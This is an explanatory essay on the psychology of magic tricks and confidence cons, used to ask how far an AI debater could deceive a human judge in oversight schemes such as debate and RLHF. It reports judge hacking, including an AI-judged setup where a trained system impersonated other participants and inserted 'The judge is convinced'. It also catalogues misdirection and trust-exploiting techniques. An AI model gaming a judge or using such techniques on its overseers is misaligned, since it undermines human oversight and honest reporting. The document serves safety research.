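# Magic, misdirection and confidence tricks: how skilled people exploit human judgment, and what a stronger optimizer might find

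## What magicians and confidence tricksters do, and why their success matters

Magic, or conjuring, is the performing art of making impossible things appear to happen. A confidence trick, or con, is a fraud in which the victim willingly hands over money or goods because the fraudster has built trust. Magicians and con artists both earn a living by producing false beliefs in competent adults, and often by steering what those adults choose. Psychologists study their methods to learn about attention, perception and trust. AI safety researchers have a more practical interest, because some plans for supervising advanced AI systems depend on a person deciding which of two arguments is right.

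### A coin vanish and a street con

The French Drop is one of the oldest ways to make a coin disappear. The magician holds the coin in plain view at the fingertips of the right hand. The left hand reaches over as if to take the coin, hiding it for about a second. During that time the coin drops into the right palm, and the left hand closes on nothing and moves away as if it held the coin. A little later, the magician opens the left hand to show that it is empty.

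Psychologists of magic separate the effect from the method. *A framework for using magic to study the mind* (Rensink and Kuhn, 2015) defines the effect as what the spectator consciously experiences, here a coin that passes from one hand to the other and then vanishes. The method is the hidden procedure that produces the effect, here the drop into the palm. Misdirection is any technique that keeps a spectator from noticing or working out the method, which includes more than making people look the wrong way. In this trick, a hand hides the falling coin even from someone staring at the right spot, so Cole and Millett (2023), in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, argue that attention plays no part in the sleight. The pretended grab is the misdirection. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* lists the French Drop under feigned actions, which mislead the spectator about what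 caused what.

The sleight takes skill. In *Magically deceptive biological motion*, Phillips, Natter and Egan (2015) filmed an expert with more than ten years of practice and a novice with one week. They cropped the picture to the torso, arms and hands and removed the sound, so that viewers could judge only from the movement. The coin really changed hands in half of the 68 clips. Thirteen students correctly named the hand holding the coin 74.2% of the time for the novice and 55.9% of the time for the expert, where guessing would give 50%. Showing them the answer after each clip did not improve their accuracy.

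Three-card Monte is a street con that takes a few minutes. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) draws on first-hand knowledge of such cons. Frank Stajano studies computer security at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that used hidden cameras to film real cons being replayed on unsuspecting people, who then got their money back. In three-card Monte, the operator shows three cards, one of them a queen, turns them face down and moves them around. A player who bets on the queen wins an amount equal to the stake. The operator can send the queen somewhere other than where it seems to go, and many people who think they can beat the game know about this move.

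Stajano and Wilson consider the move the least important part. The excited players around the table are shills, accomplices who pose as strangers. One of them wins, which convinces the mark (the intended victim) that the game pays. Another loses on an easy shuffle that the mark followed correctly, so the mark feels sharper than the other players. If the mark picks the queen, a shill places a bigger bet on it and the operator takes that bet instead. Then a shill bends a corner of the queen while the operator seems distracted. The mark bets a lot of money on the bent card and loses, because the operator has moved the bend to a different card. Marks have lost thousands of dollars this way. The gang never pays a mark, and the money that appears to change hands only circulates among its members.

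Monte is a short con, which takes minutes and targets what the mark is carrying. A long con takes days to months and targets the mark's savings. The lottery scam from the same series falls between the two. A woman picks out a wealthy-looking man in a café and charms him. An acquaintance of hers arrives and offers to sell a winning lottery ticket for £1,000, saying he cannot cash it because he is in the country illegally. She phones the lottery's helpline, and the prize turns out to be over £100,000, not the £2,800 the seller believes. She and the mark each pay half the price for a ticket that an accomplice printed after the draw. The scam had to be compressed for television. Real fraudsters usually spread it over days or weeks and add new proof at every meeting.

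*The Real Hustle* is good evidence that these cons can work, but poor evidence of how often they do, because the show left out at least one failure. When the team set up a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one applicant, who worked with the London police to help fraud victims, refused to give any information that could compromise her. The producer cut her from the episode despite Wilson's protests.

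The French Drop and Monte are both exploits: repeatable ways to produce a false belief or a harmful choice by using a regularity in how people perceive, infer or trust. People who see a hand reach for a coin, cover it and withdraw will fill in the hidden part as an ordinary transfer. People who see strangers winning money take it as independent evidence that the game is fair. Finding such an exploit does not require a theory of the mind. A performer can vary the act from night to night and keep whatever goes over well, and a Monte mob can do the same with passers-by. Any process that varies its attempts and keeps what scores well on a goal is an optimizer, whether a person or a machine carries it out. (Some psychologists add that performing for live audiences gives magicians special knowledge of human cognition. This is the insight hypothesis, and it is in dispute.)

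### Where magic and fraud part ways

A magic audience has agreed to be deceived and watches for tricks. When students in the experiment by Phillips and colleagues made mistakes, they tended to be too suspicious, saying that the coin had stayed put when it had moved, and they did this more for the expert than for the novice. Cole and Millett told online viewers that a magician would handle a coin, and asked which hand held it at the end. Across ten versions of the video, only 21% named the empty hand. The question was easier than it would be in a show because the empty hand opened before the clip ended, but when the researchers stopped a clip before that point, the figure was still only 25%.

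Neither experiment included viewers who had no reason to suspect a trick, so neither measures the effect of the warning. They do suggest that a sleight on its own works poorly on people who are looking for it. A working magician still has to fool such people because, as Rensink and Kuhn point out, a method is useless unless it fools virtually the whole audience. Talk, timing and showing the trick only once all help a performer, but the laboratory clips left out most of these.

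The mark in a con has made no such agreement, but may still be suspicious. Many people approach a Monte game sure that there is a trick to it, and they bet because they think they know what the trick is. They are right that there is sleight of hand, but they mistake a staged robbery for a game with a cheat in it. Their suspicion doesn't protect them, and in the bent-corner play it draws them in.

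Magicians and con artists also control different things. A magician controls the angle of view, the props, the order of events and when the trick ends, but has to perform for whoever bought a ticket. A con artist has less control over the setting but can choose the target. The difference isn't absolute, because a good mob can control some of its surroundings. In New York, Wilson watched two shills hold a suspicious husband at the back of the crowd until his wife had lost all her money. Mobs also turn people away, and once Wilson's face was familiar from television, they blocked him and moved him gently to the back.

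A magic trick that fails on one spectator in ten is a bad trick, but a fraud that fails on ninety-nine people in a hundred can still be profitable if approaching them costs little. Because the money comes from the few who fall for it, a con's profits are rather weak evidence of how easily the average adult would be fooled, whereas a trick that works on a full theatre is fairly strong evidence.

Magic also leaves few lasting false beliefs. Someone watching a French Drop believes for a few seconds that the coin is in the left hand, and then doesn't know where it went. They don't conclude that coins can cease to exist. In a con, the mark has to keep believing at least until the money has changed hands, which in a long con may mean months of thinking it over and talking to friends. However, Rensink and Kuhn cite an experiment in which people watched tricks presented as demonstrations of psychic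 power and came away believing more strongly in psychic phenomena. The performer's framing, rather than a limit in the methods, seems to keep the beliefs short-lived.

### The science of magic

Scientific study of conjuring began in the 1890s, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet, now better known for intelligence testing, worked with several prominent conjurors. He used the chronophotographic gun, a new camera that took pictures in rapid sequence, to break sleights of hand down into their stages. In the United States, Joseph Jastrow tested whether magicians had quicker reactions or finer senses than other people, with mixed results. Interest then faded, a decline that *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* links to the arrival of cinema. The modern field dates from the summer of 2008, when two groups of researchers, one including Stephen Macknik and the other Gustav Kuhn, published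 papers within six days of each other arguing that psychology and neuroscience should learn from conjuring. More than 150 articles have followed, but the experimental literature is smaller. In *Magic and cognition*, De Lucas and Duñabeitia (2026) searched four databases and found 55 empirical studies that met their criteria, 22 of them from the United Kingdom. Seventeen of the 55 concern attention and misdirection, the area with the most consistent results.

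### Why AI researchers ask how far a judge can be misled

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the system towards answers that the second model rates highly. The training process is therefore an optimizer for human approval. When people cannot check answers properly, they may prefer a false answer to a true one, and training will then favour the false one.

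*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to help the judge. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand or consider every factor, because strong debaters will steer towards the points that decide the question. In an idealised version, with perfect play and a judge who can only carry out quick checks, debate can settle a far larger class of problems (known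 in computer science as PSPACE) than the judge could settle alone. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

Irving and colleagues said that whether this claim holds for human judges is an empirical question. They worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and that a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They would accept a debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance, but thought that successful lies could be disastrous. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up essay, suggested that debate would make judges above some threshold of ability better and those below it worse, and that nobody knew on which side people fall. It also warned that if experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because the liars are unskilled, and more practised debaters might learn to lie successfully.

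The evidence that debate helps human judges is mixed so far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge paired claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with an AI model arguing each side. About half the judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong, and accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Having an opponent therefore seems to matter, although judges choosing between two answers were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate. Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than a lone adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge,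 but without that advantage it did not consistently beat asking the judge without any help.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the judge's weaknesses. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits and rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use professional-sounding jargon, contain common fallacies, or anchor the judge on early information. Sometimes the rewritten side accused the true culprit, and sometimes it accused an innocent suspect. Across 369 judges, who could earn a bonus for a correct verdict, the rewriting moved decisions by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically reliable alone, and the study used only four stories. An effect of that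 size will not ruin a debate between otherwise well-matched sides, but it came from prompts and light screening against AI judges, without any training of the debaters on human verdicts.

Through training, an AI system can learn to win a verdict by exploiting the judge rather than by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the judge was itself an AI model, a system trained without an opponent learned to impersonate other participants and insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". When the judge was deliberately weakened, adding an opponent and then a rebuttal made up for part of the weakness.

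A person judging an AI debate knows, like a magician's audience, that one of the speakers may be misleading, but has to come away, like a confidence trickster's mark, with a belief that others will act on. Unlike either of them, the judge also hears from a second expert who has every incentive to expose the deception. How much that helps depends partly on how good deception can get, which is why the record of human trickery is relevant.

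That record bears on two questions. The first is whether human tricksters are already near the limit of how far people can be tricked, or whether a stronger optimizer would find much more. The second is what has stopped tricksters in practice, and whether those defenses depended on someone spotting the trick or worked whether or not anyone did.

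## Misdirection: controlling what people notice

Experimenters have studied misdirection more than anything else magicians do, so it is a good starting point for asking how far a skilled deceiver can go. The usual definition, drawing attention away from the method, would include setting off a fire alarm but exclude tricks that work on memory or reasoning.

Lamont, Henderson and Smith, in *Where science and magic meet*, complain that psychologists confuse misdirection with distraction. They were criticizing a 2008 paper in which Gustav Kuhn and two colleagues compared misdirection to laboratory experiments where something suddenly appears on a screen and pulls attention off a task. A loud bang would also pull attention away from a magician with a card in his palm, but the audience would know that the bang had interrupted them and might wonder what he did in the meantime.

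Magicians prefer to draw attention to whatever seems most important to the trick. Suppose a magician asks a spectator to shuffle her chosen card into the deck, then remarks on how thoroughly she is doing it. Everyone watches the shuffle because they think the card is getting lost in the deck, but it is actually in the magician's palm. Nobody feels steered, since they would have wanted to watch the shuffle anyway. The remark also strengthens the trick by making people more convinced that the card is lost.

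In *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection*, Kuhn and three colleagues later defined misdirection broadly as anything that hides the method. They added that it fails if it also keeps spectators from experiencing the effect. It also fails if spectators notice the misdirection, because the impossible event then has an ordinary explanation.

Misdirection isn't always clearly distinct from distraction. The stage magician Blackstone had a technician chase a duck that had escaped from a box, and while the audience watched the chase, someone else took the remaining ducks out. The chase was a distraction in the ordinary sense, but it worked because people didn't recognise it as cover.

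### Perception, memory and reasoning

To work out a trick, a spectator has to perceive the method, remember it, and reason correctly about how it produced the effect. Kuhn and colleagues sort misdirection by which of these steps the magician disrupts.

Most techniques that disrupt perception work through attention. A magician can influence what people attend to, when they attend, and how much attention they have to spare. In one trick, he seems to eat a cigarette lighter, but he gets rid of it before he pretends to put it in his mouth. People miss this because they think the trick hasn't started. He can also ask a spectator to count the face cards as he deals, which leaves her less attention for watching his hands.

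Other perceptual techniques block the view or mask one sensation with another. A magician turns sideways so that his body hides the hand going into his pocket, even from spectators who are watching for it. A pickpocket presses hard on a wrist so that the victim doesn't feel the watch come off.

Misdirection of memory works on people who saw what happened. A magician shuffles the cards himself, and later, while summing up the trick so far, he says that the spectator shuffled them. If she accepts this, she loses the detail that would have explained the trick. Magicians also leave time between the method and the effect, and keep the important props dull. By the time the magician pretends to read her mind, a spectator who quickly wrote a word on a scrap of paper may have forgotten writing it.

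In the third branch, spectators perceive and remember everything relevant but draw the wrong conclusion. In one trick, a spectator chooses a number from one to four, and the magician opens an envelope and takes out a slip that correctly predicts it. The envelope held a prediction for each of the four numbers. People miss this because they assume that a trick has only one possible ending. They also tend to assume that nobody would put an absurd amount of work into a trick, so they rule out explanations that require it. That assumption helps any deceiver who is willing to work harder than the audience thinks reasonable, and it might help a machine that doesn't get tired or bored even more than it helps a magician.

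Magicians have produced many such classifications, and before this one appeared, Lamont and colleagues had argued that none was obviously better than the rest. Sorting by psychological mechanism is an improvement where psychologists understand the mechanism, and they understand attention fairly well. The reasoning branch is closer to a list of ruses, and Kuhn and his co-authors admit that it is loosely defined. Some techniques appear in two places. Confusing the audience, for instance, uses up attention and overloads memory. Most of the experiments concern attention, so the evidence covers only part of what magicians do.

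### Looking without seeing

Psychologists call attention overt when people turn their eyes to something, and covert when they attend to it without moving their eyes. A driver uses covert attention to keep track of a cyclist at the edge of view.

The eyes take in a wide scene, but they see fine detail only near the point of gaze. Attention then selects part of that scene, or one feature of one object, for further processing. People usually attend to what they are looking at, but they can attend to something else. They may never become aware of what they don't attend to, even when it is in plain view. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible event because attention is on something else. Change blindness is the failure to notice that something has changed.

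In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, people count basketball passes in a video, and many miss a gorilla on the screen for five seconds. A later experiment tracked viewers' eyes and found that the people who missed the gorilla had looked at it about as often, and for about as long, as those who noticed.

*Blinded by magic* (Barnhart and Goldinger, 2014) describes how Kuhn and Tatler brought this question to conjuring in 2005. Kuhn, who performed the trick live, put a cigarette in his mouth the wrong way round and picked up a lighter. He noticed his mistake and, while turning the cigarette round, dropped the lighter into his lap. As he opened his hand to show that the lighter had gone, he dropped the cigarette too, in full view against his dark shirt. He then snapped his fingers and showed that the cigarette had also vanished.

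Only two of the 20 spectators saw the cigarette fall. Most people were looking at the hand that had held the lighter, and those who noticed the cigarette hardly differed in their eye movements from those who missed it. When Kuhn repeated the trick, everyone saw the cigarette fall, but only four moved their eyes to it. The others presumably noticed it by shifting covert attention.

People who say they saw the method may only have guessed it. Kuhn and Findlay tested this with a video of a vanishing lighter and a second version with the falling lighter digitally removed. Nobody who watched the edited version claimed to have seen how the lighter disappeared, although 40% guessed correctly when asked to guess. People can apparently tell seeing from guessing, and report it honestly. But nobody who missed the falling lighter in the unedited version guessed the method, so a few viewers of that version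 may have guessed correctly and then said they saw it.

The cigarette experiment also has a timing problem. The cigarette was visible for about 140 milliseconds, and a person needs at least 150 to plan and make an eye movement. Nobody could have looked at it in response to seeing it fall, so it isn't surprising that gaze made little difference.

Barnhart and Goldinger designed a slower trick. In their video, a magician lays a half-dollar coin on a patterned mat, covers it with a napkin, and puts a second napkin on the other side of the mat. While showing the camera the inside of a paper cup, he pulls a hidden string that slides the coin across the mat from the first napkin to the second. The coin is in full view for about 550 milliseconds. The researchers didn't tell the student viewers that this was a magic trick, and they stopped the video before the coin reappeared. Then they asked where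 the coin was. A viewer who missed the move would name the first napkin, so the researchers didn't have to rely on viewers' accounts of what they saw.

Eighteen of 33 students missed the coin. At the midpoint of its journey, they were looking no farther from it than those who noticed it. But over the whole 550 milliseconds, the students who missed it directed over 60% of their looks at the cup, compared with about 35% for the others, and looked less at the gap the coin was crossing. So where people look matters when the event lasts long enough for them to look at it. Many of those who noticed the coin must still have seen it out of the corner of their eye.

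People seem to be poor judges of how they noticed something. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a 2018 experiment with four magic tricks in which viewers who spotted the method tended to believe they had been looking straight at it. Eye-tracking showed that most had seen it in their peripheral vision. Compared with viewers who had missed the method, they also thought other people were more likely to spot it.

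People can also look straight at an object and miss what happens to it. *The role of audience participation and task relevance on change detection* (Smith, 2015) describes a coin trick in which viewers had to guess whether a coin would land heads or tails. As the magician passed the coin from hand to hand, he swapped it for a different one. Viewers looked at the coin throughout but didn't notice the swap, apparently because they were attending to which side was up rather than which coin it was.

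Smith then tested this with an online card game. Forty-two people either sorted playing cards by dragging them with a mouse or watched what they took to be another player doing so. Sometimes a card changed colour as it moved, for example from a seven of hearts to a seven of spades. When the sorting rule didn't involve colour, people caught 72% of the changes while watching but only 47% while sorting. When the rule did involve colour, people who were sorting caught about 75%. This gives some support to magicians' long-standing advice to give volunteers something to do, although Smith didn't track anyone's eyes and each rule had only about 14 players. The players knew that cards might change and had been told to report it, so a general warning evidently doesn't help much when the task makes the feature that changes seem unimportant.

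Covert attention involves no obvious movement, so researchers usually have to infer it from what people notice. In *Microsaccades reflect the dynamics of misdirected attention in magic*, Barnhart, Costela and colleagues (2019) looked for a more direct sign in microsaccades, the tiny, involuntary eye movements that occur once or twice a second even when people try to hold their gaze still. Students watched the sliding-coin videos while memorising coloured dots inside the cup and keeping track of the coin below it. Their microsaccades were mostly horizontal until the coin was due to move and then became more vertical, consistent with attention being split between the cup and the coin. Among students who had to keep their gaze on the cup, the microsaccades tended towards the coin's destination and then back towards the dots.

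This suggests that a camera could detect some of what a person is covertly attending to. It doesn't show that microsaccades can predict who will miss a trick, because the students gave the coin's location correctly 94% of the time. They knew in advance that the coin might move, and they received feedback after each of 48 trials. Knowing what to watch for seems to have kept them from being fooled, even with a second task competing for their attention.

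Blinking may also help the magician. In a 2016 experiment that De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe, people watching a magic trick tended to blink at the same moments, and these blinks clustered around the magician's secret actions rather than the apparently impossible events. The researchers took the blinks as a sign that attention relaxes at those moments. This would fit the old advice to do the secret work just after a joke or a climax, but the correlation doesn't show that the blinks made anyone miss the method.

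### When the magician's face and voice matter

Magicians commonly say that an audience looks where the performer looks. Hergovich and Oberfichtner (2016), in *Magic and Misdirection*, tested this with a video based on the cups and balls, a classic routine in which balls appear and disappear under cups. The performer lifted a cup and put a large green ball inside it, in plain view for about a tenth of a second, which the researchers deliberately made easy to spot. Each of 120 people watched one of five versions of the video twice, and after each viewing tried to explain how the ball had got under the cup. The table gives the number who failed, out of the 24 who watched each version.

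| What the performer did while loading the ball | First viewing | Second viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Kept looking at the middle of the table | 1 | 0 |
| Looked up at the camera | 13 | 1 |
| Revealed a small red ball elsewhere | 13 | 4 |
| Looked sideways at an empty part of the table | 9 | 3 |
| Looked sideways at the red ball | 16 | 7 |

A glance was enough to make about half the viewers miss an otherwise obvious method. The eye-contact version barely reduced the time people spent looking at the place where the ball went in, so most of its effect must have been on covert attention. Where people looked still made some difference overall. In the second around the loading, those who missed the method looked at that area for 484 milliseconds, compared with 754 for those who got it right. The differences among the four kinds of misdirection were too small to rank them. The measure is also slightly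 imprecise, since a third of those who explained the method correctly after the first viewing said they had only suspected it. Some of them explained that they had seen it but thought the question was another trick.

Other experiments found no such benefit. Cole and Millett filmed the French Drop with the magician looking either at the empty hand or at the hand that still held the coin. Twelve of 48 viewers picked the empty hand when he looked at it, and 14 of 48 when he looked at the other. In a separate comparison, nine of 48 picked the empty hand whether or not his head was hidden. Since a hand already hides the falling coin, drawing attention elsewhere cannot hide it more. Nor did looking at the empty hand make the false transfer more believable, as it might have. But the evidence is weak, because the statistical analysis of the two directions of gaze favoured "no effect" by only about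 two and a half to one, and the trick fooled few people in any version.

A visible face can weaken a trick. Hergovich and Oberfichtner describe an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which viewers watched 100 clips of a magician either tossing a coin from one hand to the other or pretending to. In half the clips, a black rectangle covered his face and shoulders. Viewers reported seeing more tosses when they couldn't see his face. Hergovich and Oberfichtner object that a large black rectangle is hardly a neutral comparison, and note that the magician looked at the camera during every toss. Eye contact draws attention away from the hands, which is useful for hiding a secret move but a drawback when the audience has to believe they saw a coin fly from one hand to the other.

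In a 2026 experiment on three-card Monte, De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that viewers were about equally likely to notice an identifying mark on a card whether the magician's patter matched the movement of the cards, contradicted it, or was absent. The mark was fully visible, so the explanation for the French Drop doesn't apply. The researchers suggest that patter adds little once the sleight of hand is good enough. They did not test the effect of the shills.

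The cups-and-balls result still stands, but these null results show that looking or talking doesn't help every trick. A glance seems most useful when the method is in plain view and the audience would otherwise be watching it.

The evidence for this is consistent but not very strong. Several laboratories have independently found that where people look doesn't always determine what they notice. But De Lucas and Duñabeitia had serious concerns about the quality of five of the 17 attention studies in their review, compared with two of the other 38, and rated only three of the 17 as relatively strong. The median study in the whole review had 50 participants. A study of that size can detect the jump from one person in 24 to 13 in 24, but could easily miss a moderate effect.

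Most of the experiments also used video, which may understate what a live performer can do. Ninety per cent of spectators missed the falling cigarette in the live show, and 43% missed it in a later video version. But the cigarette was visible for about 240 milliseconds in the video, 100 milliseconds longer than in the live show, which may explain part of the difference.

### What a second viewing changes

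Repeating a trick usually exposes it, at least when the method is in plain view. With repetition, the number of people who missed the cigarette fell from 18 to none, and failures in the cups-and-balls experiment fell from 43% to 12.5%. But of the 18 students who missed the sliding coin when it was the first thing they saw, about a third missed it again on a second viewing.

However, these viewers went into the second viewing knowing that there was something to find, and roughly what it was. After the first viewing, Barnhart and Goldinger told students whether their answer was right, and encouraged those who had missed the coin to work out where they went wrong. Hergovich and Oberfichtner had asked how the green ball got under the cup. Someone who watches again with no reason for suspicion might do much worse.

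Knowing the question in advance also helps on a first viewing. Barnhart and Goldinger showed another group three videos in which the coin stayed put, and asked after each one where it was. When the coin finally moved, only six of the 34 students missed it. Many magicians would expect the earlier videos to lull people, since magicians often perform an action honestly a few times before faking it. The researchers think these students had learned that they only needed to track the coin, which left them with attention to spare. Boredom with the cup could also explain the result.

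This is mildly encouraging for people judging a written argument. They can reread any passage, so a deception that depends on their attention being elsewhere at one moment should work less well in writing than on stage. They still need some idea of which passage to doubt, and an honest opponent could point to one.

Kuhn and his co-authors say a key rule of magic is never to repeat an effect with the same method. Lamont and colleagues deny that any such general rule exists. The Six Card Repeat, a classic trick, uses the same method to produce the same effect several times in a row. Repetition also does little to expose a sleight hidden by the hand, such as the French Drop, and some illusions persist even in people who know the secret. Magicians regularly fool other magicians with familiar methods, because the victims don't recognise them in a new setting.

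## False perceptions and false explanations

Someone who misses a falling cigarette doesn't know where it went, and can usually find out by looking again. Magicians can also make people see an event that never happened, or accept a wrong explanation. Those people may be puzzled by how the trick ended, but they don't doubt the part they got wrong, so they have no reason to re-examine it.

### Seeing what was never there

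In the vanishing ball illusion, a magician throws a ball into the air and catches it, usually twice. He then makes the same movement with the ball hidden in his hand, and many people see it go up and disappear. Thomas and Didierjean (2016), in *The ball vanishes in the air*, trace the research back to 1900, when Norman Triplett tested a version of the trick. The performer sat behind a teacher's desk and dropped the ball between his legs before pretending to throw it. Of those watching, 47% said they had seen the ball rise on the fake throw.

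In *There's more to magic than meets the eye* (2006), Kuhn and Land tracked the eyes of 38 people watching a video of a magician who threw a ball into the air and then pretended to throw it again. When the magician looked up as if following the ball, 68% saw it rise. When he looked at the hand that was hiding it, only 32% did. Those who saw the ball remembered it vividly, and typically explained that someone beyond the top of the screen had caught it. Most viewers also said they had watched the ball the whole time. But on the real throws, most had glanced at the magician's face before looking at the ball, and on the fake throw, few looked at the place where the ball supposedly vanished. Viewers' expectations seem to have shaped what they reported but not where they looked.

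Kuhn and Land concluded that the magician's gaze caused the illusion, but looking at the hand could have given the method away. Thomas and Didierjean (2015) tested both explanations in *No need for a social cue!* The illusion was about as common when a black mask hid the magician's head (71%) as when viewers could see him look up (68%), and it was no less common when he stared at the camera throughout (88% against 73%). Looking at the hand during the fake throw reduced the rate from 70% to 32.5%. The throwing movement and the earlier real throws therefore seem to be enough to produce the illusion, and the magician mainly has to avoid drawing attention to the hand.

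Magicians have generally assumed that the real throws are essential. Kuhn and Rensink (2016), in *The Vanishing Ball Illusion*, showed 50 students either one real throw followed by the fake one, or the fake throw alone. The illusion fooled 64% of the first group and 32% of the second. So knowing what a throw looks like is enough to fool some people, and seeing a real throw first fools more. But among those who were fooled, the ball seemed to reach the same height in both groups. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a similar pattern with a coin. A sound that matched the throw made more people see the coin rise, but it didn't strengthen the illusion for those who saw it.

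Kuhn and Rensink's students knew they were watching a magic trick and had to work out how it was done. Thomas and Didierjean's students thought they were in a memory experiment, and in most versions the illusion fooled only slightly more of them. They also saw two real throws instead of one, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little sign that a general warning protects people from this illusion.

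The vanishing ball trick starts with a real ball, but *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* (Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies, 2016) tested a trick that uses no object. The researchers recruited 420 people online and showed them each five silent videos of a magician sitting at a table with a brass cup. In the first four, he used the same object, such as a silver coin, a red ball or a crayon. In the fifth, he pretended to take something out of the cup and make it vanish, but his hand was empty throughout. After each video, people wrote down what it had shown.

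The researchers counted 136 people, or 32%, as having experienced an object in the last video. But 91 of these wrote only that the magician had taken "something" from the cup, which could be a reasonable guess about a movement they hadn't seen clearly. The other 45, or 11% of all participants, named an object. Of these, 39 named the one from the earlier videos and six said it was a coin, perhaps because people expect magicians to make coins vanish.

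People also rated how magical each video was, on a scale from "not at all" to "very". For the last video, the average rating was about 1 out of 100 among those who reported no object, 9 among those who reported "something", and 33 among those who named an object. The vanish with a real object had averaged 54. Nobody reported a non-existent object in the first four videos, so careless answers probably don't explain the result. A silent mime evidently made some people believe they had been shown an object, but their written answers don't establish the researchers' claim that 32% had a visual impression of one.

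### Why a sensible observer can be wrong

Tompkins and colleagues take their result as support for the inferential account of perception. On this account, what people see is a best guess about the world, based partly on the light reaching their eyes and partly on what they expect. De Lucas and Duñabeitia note that other researchers have applied a Bayesian version of this account to magic tricks. An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly to believe an explanation after seeing new evidence. The observer multiplies how likely the explanation was beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, then compares the result with those for every other explanation.

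As an illustration, suppose that a throwing gesture releases a ball 99% of the time, and that a released ball goes unseen 10% of the time because it is small, fast or away from the centre of view. An observer who sees no ball has two explanations to compare:

- The magician threw the ball and the observer missed it: 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099.
- The ball never left the hand, so there was nothing to see: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

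The probability that the magician threw the ball is 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.01), or about 91%. The observer has reasoned correctly. Fake throws are rare in ordinary life, and the magician has made this one look real.

The answer depends a lot on the starting belief. An observer who suspects a trick, and puts the chance of a real throw at 80%, should be only 29% sure the throw was real after seeing no ball. With the same 10% chance of missing the ball, a real throw remains the more likely explanation only if the starting belief is above about 91%. Seeing one real throw could raise many people's starting belief above that level. This would fit Kuhn and Rensink's finding that the real throw changed how many people saw the ball, but not how high it seemed to go.

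However, Bayes' rule produces a degree of belief, while the viewers reported an experience. A perfect reasoner would say that the ball had probably gone up and that they had missed it, but people who fall for the trick say they saw it go up. The account also needs further assumptions to explain why about a third of viewers aren't fooled by the same video.

The 10% miss rate has another problem. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* points out that people wrongly assume they take in a scene in full detail. Someone who expects to miss only 1% of thrown balls should be about 50% sure of the throw, not 91%, so overconfidence in their eyesight should give people some protection from the illusion. If the visual system follows Bayes' rule, it must use different numbers from those people would give if asked. Without a way to measure those numbers, researchers could make the account fit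 almost any result.

In their later experiment, Thomas and Didierjean tested a more specific mechanism, called representational momentum. When a moving object disappears, people tend to place its last position farther along its path than it really was. If this error produced the vanishing ball illusion, people more prone to the error should see the illusion more often. But among 42 students, those who saw the illusion were less prone to the error than those who didn't. The researchers say the mechanism behind the trick is still poorly understood.

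Ecological psychologists reject the idea that perception is guesswork. James Gibson, who founded the approach, held that, apart from cases such as mirages, people who are neither ill nor drugged cannot see an object unless the light carries information about one. The Phantom Vanish Trick counts against this view, though less so if most of the 136 only inferred that there was "something". *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* draws on Gibson's idea that people perceive what a scene offers them. Most spectators take the back of an open hand to mean that the hand is empty, while a magician sees a place to hide a coin. On either theory, the magician succeeds by making an unusual situation look like a common one.

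### Filling in what is hidden

In amodal completion, people fill in the hidden parts of an object. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* explains that the hidden part is "amodal" because people don't see it or sense it in any other way, yet they are aware that the object continues there. This happens with every solid object, since the front hides the back.

The multiplying ball trick is one of the puzzles in *Cognitive conflict and restructuring*. The magician holds up a small red ball, shakes his hand and produces a second one. Viewers assume both balls are solid, but one is a hollow half-shell that looks like a whole ball from the front. It was covering the other ball.

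People seem to perceive a whole ball, rather than just believe that one is there. When they put a finger inside such a shell and look at it from the front, the finger can feel shorter, as if to make room for the missing back of the ball. *The Shrunken Finger Illusion* (2016), a blog post by an ecological psychologist, criticises how the researchers presented this finding but accepts that the effect is real and that people sometimes perceive hidden objects.

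Part of the filling in may happen in the imagination rather than in vision. In one classic trick, a magician seems to cut a rope in half but really cuts a small piece off one end. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe an experiment in which researchers adapted this trick and two others so that people could follow them without sight. The adapted tricks seemed about as magical as the visual versions.

People also tend to experience the space behind an object as empty. Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll (2020), in *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks*, give the example of a cigarette that seems to vanish when it is only behind the magician's finger. They suggest that the visual system avoids interpretations that depend on an exact line of sight. A cigarette behind the finger would come into view if the viewer moved slightly, so its being hidden there seems like an unlikely coincidence, although the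 magician has deliberately arranged it. *The illusion of absence* uses the same idea to explain a class of road accidents in which a cyclist seems to appear from nowhere because the driver experienced a blind zone as empty.

Ekroll argues in *Learning About Perception by Studying the Art of Magic* that many tricks work much better than anyone would expect from the secret method and the known psychology. If that's right, magicians have used trial and error to find some exploits that psychologists can't yet explain, and the current list of human perceptual weaknesses is probably incomplete.

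### Planting the wrong explanation

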